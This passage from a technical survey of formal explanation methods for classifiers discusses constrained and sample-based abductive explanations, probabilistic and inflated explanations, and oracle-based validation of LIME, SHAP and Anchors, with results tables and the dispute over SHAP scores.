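On the Adult data, the rules roughly halved the length of the abductive explanations. In some cases across the datasets, the smallest contrastive explanation grew from one feature to 14 or 15, because the single-feature change that had altered the class produced an input that the rules exclude. For boosted trees, the rules increased the time to compute an abductive explanation only from 80 to 82 milliseconds, but increased the time for a contrastive one from 97 to 151.

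Learned rules can be wrong, and the guarantee then fails on real inputs. The rules were more than 99% accurate on average on held-out data, but the method extracted almost 2,000 of them per dataset. If each of 2,000 rules excludes 1% of new inputs, the average new input breaks 20 rules, although a few unusual inputs may account for most of the violations. To limit the effect of wrong rules, Yu and colleagues run a second deletion loop over the rules to find an irreducible set that the explanation needs. A reader can then inspect those few rules and reject the explanation if one looks false.

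Images are a harder case. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues acknowledge in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* that there may be no formula for the set of valid images. Considering only inputs close to the instance is a partial substitute, since a slightly altered photograph usually still looks like a photograph.

### Explanations that exist only because of a constraint

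A constraint can also produce an explanation that misrepresents the model. Yu and colleagues mention a classifier that outputs 1 when at least two of three Boolean features a, b and c are 1. Suppose the instance is (1,1,0) and the constraint says that a and b are both 1 whenever c is 0. Fixing c at 0 is then sufficient for class 1. But c = 0 counts against class 1 in the classifier itself, and it is sufficient only because the constraint then requires a and b to be 1.

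Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such explanations superfluous. They compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies, and discard one if another sufficient set covers all of its inputs and more. In the example, c = 0 covers only (1,1,0), whereas a = 1 covers (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), all of which have class 1. This rule therefore eliminates {c} and leaves {a} and {b}.

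Comparing coverage can also greatly reduce the number of explanations. Suppose a classifier with 20 Boolean features outputs the value of the last one, and this feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 19 are 1. If all 20 features are 1 in the instance, every set of ten of the first 19 is an explanation, and so is the last feature alone. Comparing coverage reduces these 92,379 explanations to one, the last feature.

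The comparison is hard to compute, however. Deciding whether a set is sufficient is coNP-complete, but deciding whether a sufficient set also passes the comparison is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Π₂ᵖ is like Σ₂ᵖ, the complexity class associated with finding smallest explanations, except that "for every" comes before "there is". Cooper and Amgoud prove that one call per feature to an oracle for this harder problem is enough to find an explanation that passes. Their paper is theoretical and does not show how long this would take on real models.

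### Shorter explanations with less certainty

Even with constraints, an explanation may be too long to read. Accepting some exceptions can shorten it. Marques-Silva notes that if every input has a positive probability, a set is sufficient exactly when the class stays the same with probability 1. A probabilistic explanation lowers this requirement to, say, 95%.

The 20-feature majority classifier, which outputs 1 when at least 11 features are 1, shows how many fewer features an explanation can fix if it doesn't have to guarantee the class. When all 20 features are 1, guaranteeing class 1 requires fixing 11 of them. The table shows the probability of class 1 when fewer are fixed and each free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

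| Features fixed at 1 | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 84.9% |
| 6 | 91.0% |
| 7 | 95.4% |
| 8 | 98.1% |
| 11 | 100% |

Seven features are enough for a threshold of 95%. Unlike a full guarantee, this result depends on the assumed distribution. If each free feature is 1 only 30% of the time, the same seven features make class 1 only 58% likely.

Probabilistic explanations are also harder to compute. An ordinary oracle can reject a set of features after finding one counterexample, but a probabilistic oracle has to count or weigh the counterexamples. The probabilistic condition is not monotone, as the earlier Anchors example showed, so deleting features in a single pass can leave unnecessary ones.

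### Broader explanations with ranges of values

Replacing exact values with ranges keeps the guarantee and extends it to more inputs. For example, on the domain from 0 to 3, the two-neuron network's explanations x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 each cover a single line, so neither is broader than the other. But the network predicts class 2 whenever x₁ is below 2, regardless of x₂, and whenever x₂ is above ½, regardless of x₁. The explanation x₁ < 2 covers two thirds of the domain and x₂ > ½ covers five sixths, which is a reason to prefer the second.

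One way to compute these "inflated" explanations is to start from an abductive explanation and widen one feature's range at a time, asking the oracle after each step whether every input within the ranges still has the same class. The order matters because widening one range may leave less room to widen the next. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) instead seeks the explanation that covers as much of the input space as possible. This measure can mislead if most real inputs lie in a small part of the domain.

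The user can also say which cases matter. A credit analyst might supply 20 earlier rejections that look alike and ask for an explanation that applies to at least 15 of them. *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute explanations that are guaranteed correct and cover enough of the user's examples. A variant covers as many of them as possible. Finding an explanation with enough coverage is harder than finding an ordinary one, and has the same level of complexity as finding a smallest one. But when there are dozens of valid explanations, coverage is a more meaningful basis for choosing one than the order in which a program happened to test the features.

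### Errors in the encoder or the solver

The reader of an explanation has to trust the solver's answer that no counterexample exists. Ignatiev points out in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (2020) that SAT and SMT solvers can produce a proof of this answer, which a separate program can check. The checker can be much simpler than the solver, so it is easier to get right. Ignatiev sees no conceptual obstacle to extracting proofs from other solvers, such as those for integer programming.

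Each explanation needs only one such proof, showing that the final set is sufficient, because the stored counterexamples already show that no feature can be removed.

The proof shows that the constraints have no solution, but not that they describe the deployed model. If the encoder swapped two weights, the proof would be valid for a different network. The tests described earlier, which compare the encoding's outputs with the model's, are therefore still necessary. A stronger safeguard is to prove the encoder correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Even then, a proof about exact real numbers does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

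### Testing LIME, SHAP and Anchors with an oracle

An oracle can check and shorten another explainer's output. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, built a tool that does this and also repairs insufficient explanations. To repair one, the tool starts with all the instance's features and tries deleting them one at a time, beginning with those outside the original explanation. This tends to preserve the original features but does not guarantee the smallest possible change.

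One example is a model that assigns animals to seven classes, with one small tree per class. Each tree tests one feature and gives its class a score, and the model picks the class with the highest score. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors gives the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset matches the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Two of the rule's four features, hair and teeth, do not appear in the model.

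The repaired explanation is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". These six features determine the scores of the other six classes, which all lie between −0.055 and −0.053. The reptile score is 0.029 if the animal is venomous and −0.044 if it is not, so it is the highest in both cases.

Ignatiev and colleagues then tested explanations for every distinct row of five datasets. The models were boosted trees with 50 depth-3 trees per class. Ignatiev's 2020 paper adds results for SHAP. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were not sufficient, followed by the average number of features in the Anchors rules and in the irreducible explanations the tool made from them.

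| Dataset | LIME, not sufficient | SHAP, not sufficient | Anchors, not sufficient | Size, Anchors | Size, abductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.3% | 70.7% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 24.0% | 17.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 85.9% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas | 71.9% | 60.4% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German | 85.3% | 63.0% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Validation took an average of 0.05 to 1.33 seconds per explanation. Repair took longer, averaging more than eight seconds on the German credit data.

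These failure rates are high partly because the standard is strict. A single counterexample anywhere in the input domain makes an explanation fail, even if it describes a person who could not exist. Anchors rules are only meant to be right most of the time, while LIME and SHAP assign weights to features and do not select a sufficient set. To test LIME, the researchers therefore had to give it a target size, which they took from an abductive explanation. The results are a good reason not to treat these tools' outputs as guarantees, but they do not show that the tools fail at what they were designed to do.

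Yu and colleagues measured how much impossible inputs contribute to the failures by repeating the test with the rules learned from data. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were sufficient, averaged over their 62 datasets.

| Tool | Model | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | decision list | 6% | 31% |
| LIME | boosted trees | 38% | 61% |
| LIME | binarised network | 8% | 48% |
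| SHAP | decision list | 49% | 92% |
| SHAP | boosted trees | 73% | 94% |
| SHAP | binarised network | 59% | 95% |
| Anchors | decision list | 24% | 74% |
| Anchors | boosted trees | 14% | 73% |
| Anchors | binarised network | 7% | 70% |

Most of the failures of SHAP and Anchors disappeared. SHAP's high figures should be read with some caution, because the researchers counted every feature whose score supported the prediction as part of the explanation. A larger set is more likely to be sufficient, and most of the sufficient sets contained unnecessary features. The rules may also exclude some real inputs.

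Narodytska and colleagues judged Anchors by its own measure, precision. Among the inputs that match a rule, precision is the share that get the predicted class. They encoded binarised networks as propositional formulas and used a model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. Anchors' own estimates of precision averaged about 0.99 on all three datasets. Over 300 inputs per dataset, these estimates differed from the model counter's results by an average of 0.13 on Lending, 0.25 on Recidivism and 0.34 on Adult. When they counted only inputs that differed from the explained instance on at most half of the features outside the rule, the gaps fell to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

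The count weights every combination of values equally, whereas the precision Anchors estimates depends on how it generates samples. Part of the gap may therefore come from this difference in distribution. But someone who reads "99% precision" without knowing how Anchors samples could easily expect too much of the rule.

### Explanations that hold on a sample

If a model is secret or too large to encode, the definition of a sufficient set can be applied to a list of inputs and the classes the model assigns to them. A sample-based explanation is an irreducible set of features for which every listed input that matches the instance on those features has the same class as the instance. Cooper and Amgoud note that this is equivalent to adding an artificial constraint that only the listed inputs are possible. The deletion loop therefore works unchanged, and its oracle only has to scan the list.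 With 10,000 inputs and 20 features, finding an explanation takes at most about four million comparisons, however complicated the model is.

The guarantee does not extend beyond the list. Cooper and Amgoud give an example with the classifier (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) and six sampled inputs:

| Input | Class |
|---|---|
| (0,1,0,0) | 0 |
| (0,1,0,1) | 0 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 0 |
| (0,0,1,1) | 1 |
| (1,1,1,1) | 1 |
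| (1,1,0,1) | 1 |

For the instance (1,1,1,1), the sample-based explanations are {1} and {3,4}, but the true explanations are {1,2} and {3,4}. Feature 1 looks sufficient only because the sample contains no input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Only two inputs in the sample match {1}, and one of them is the instance itself. Reporting the number of matching inputs with each sample-based explanation would help readers notice such cases.

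Sample-based explanations can also contradict one another. Suppose a sample contains mice and eagles but no platypus. "It feeds its young milk" may then explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "it lays eggs" why an eagle is not. A platypus matches both explanations, which predict different classes. This cannot happen with explanations that hold over the whole domain, because the classifier would have to assign two classes to any input that matched both.

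In *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025), Marques-Silva and colleagues developed faster algorithms for sample-based explanations. They also point out that a model's details may reveal sensitive information, which is another reason to work only from its outputs. Finding a smallest sample-based explanation is still computationally hard, so Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva developed CovAXp, a heuristic that looks for small ones.

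These methods make an exact statement about a known list, whereas Anchors gives an estimate. This is most useful when the list itself matters, for example when an auditor wants to explain a bank's past decisions. For a new applicant, the quality of the explanation is limited by the quality of the sample.

### The dispute over SHAP scores

An oracle cannot check SHAP scores for sufficiency, because they are not claims about sufficiency. Létoffé and colleagues nevertheless argue that the scores can mislead, because a feature can score zero even though it belongs to an abductive explanation. They demonstrate this with a model of two Boolean features that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the model outputs 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0.

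At the instance (1,1), the output is 1, and fixing x₁ guarantees it. Fixing x₂ does not, so {1} is the only abductive explanation and feature 2 is irrelevant. SHAP works with the average output when certain features are fixed:

| Features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Feature x₁ raises the average by 1/4 if it joins first and lowers it by 1/4 if it joins second, so its score is 0. Feature x₂ raises the average by 1/2 if it joins first and has no effect if it joins second, so its score is 1/4. SHAP therefore assigns a nonzero score only to the irrelevant feature. The same thing happens in the earlier regression example with real-valued features, where the scores are 0 and 1/2. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous model with these scores, so sudden jumps in the output are not the cause.

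A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores only divide the gap between this output and the average output among the features. Knowing that x₂ = 1 does raise the expected output, from 3/4 to 5/4, and the definition does not imply that a feature with a score of zero is irrelevant. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but a user who takes zero to mean "this feature does not matter" would still be misled. The score of x₁ is zero, yet changing x₁ alone raises the output from 1 to 3/2, while changing x₂ alone leaves it unchanged.

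Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence of SHAP, that it is widely used and has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Their constructed examples do not justify so broad a demand, because they do not show how often trained models have such misleading scores.

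An alternative payoff is 1 for a sufficient set of features and 0 otherwise. Under this payoff, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0 in the two-feature example. For x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃) at (1,1,1), x₁ scores 2/3 and x₂ and x₃ each score 1/6, which is the same ranking that SHAP gives. The tool nuSHAP estimates these scores. For complex models it tests sufficiency on a sample, so those scores have the weaknesses of sample-based explanations.

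Létoffé and colleagues ran both tools on the same samples from 11 datasets and compared their rankings. They measured the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1, with most weight on the first three. The table shows the average overlap for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | decision tree | 0.84 |
| Mux6 | decision tree | 0.70 |
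| Corral | logistic regression | 0.53 |
| Adult | logistic regression | 0.37 |
| Connect-4 | nearest neighbours | 0.21 |
| DNA | boosted trees | 0.17 |
| MNIST | convolutional network | 0.00 |

They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is true of the digit images but not of Iris or Mux6. Low overlap is less surprising when there are hundreds of features, since two rankings may agree broadly without sharing their top five. The comparison measures disagreement, which counts against SHAP only for readers who already accept that importance should be based on sufficiency.

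### Tests with human users

No published experiments appear to test whether abductive explanations help people understand a model or make better decisions. Researchers have run user studies of LIME and SHAP, for example to measure how well people predict a model's behaviour after seeing explanations of it.

Work on formal explanations judges interpretability by explanation size. Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness, and Cooper and Amgoud justify irreducible explanations on the grounds that people can process only so much information. Both choices are reasonable, but neither shows that a loan officer would understand a five-feature explanation better than a chart of SHAP scores.

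The guarantee would make such an experiment fairly easy to design. Participants could see an explanation and then several new applicants, and say for each one whether the explanation determines the model's answer. It does for applicants who match all the listed values, and the correct response for anyone else is "cannot tell". The experiment could also test for the likely misreading that the model ignores every feature missing from the explanation.
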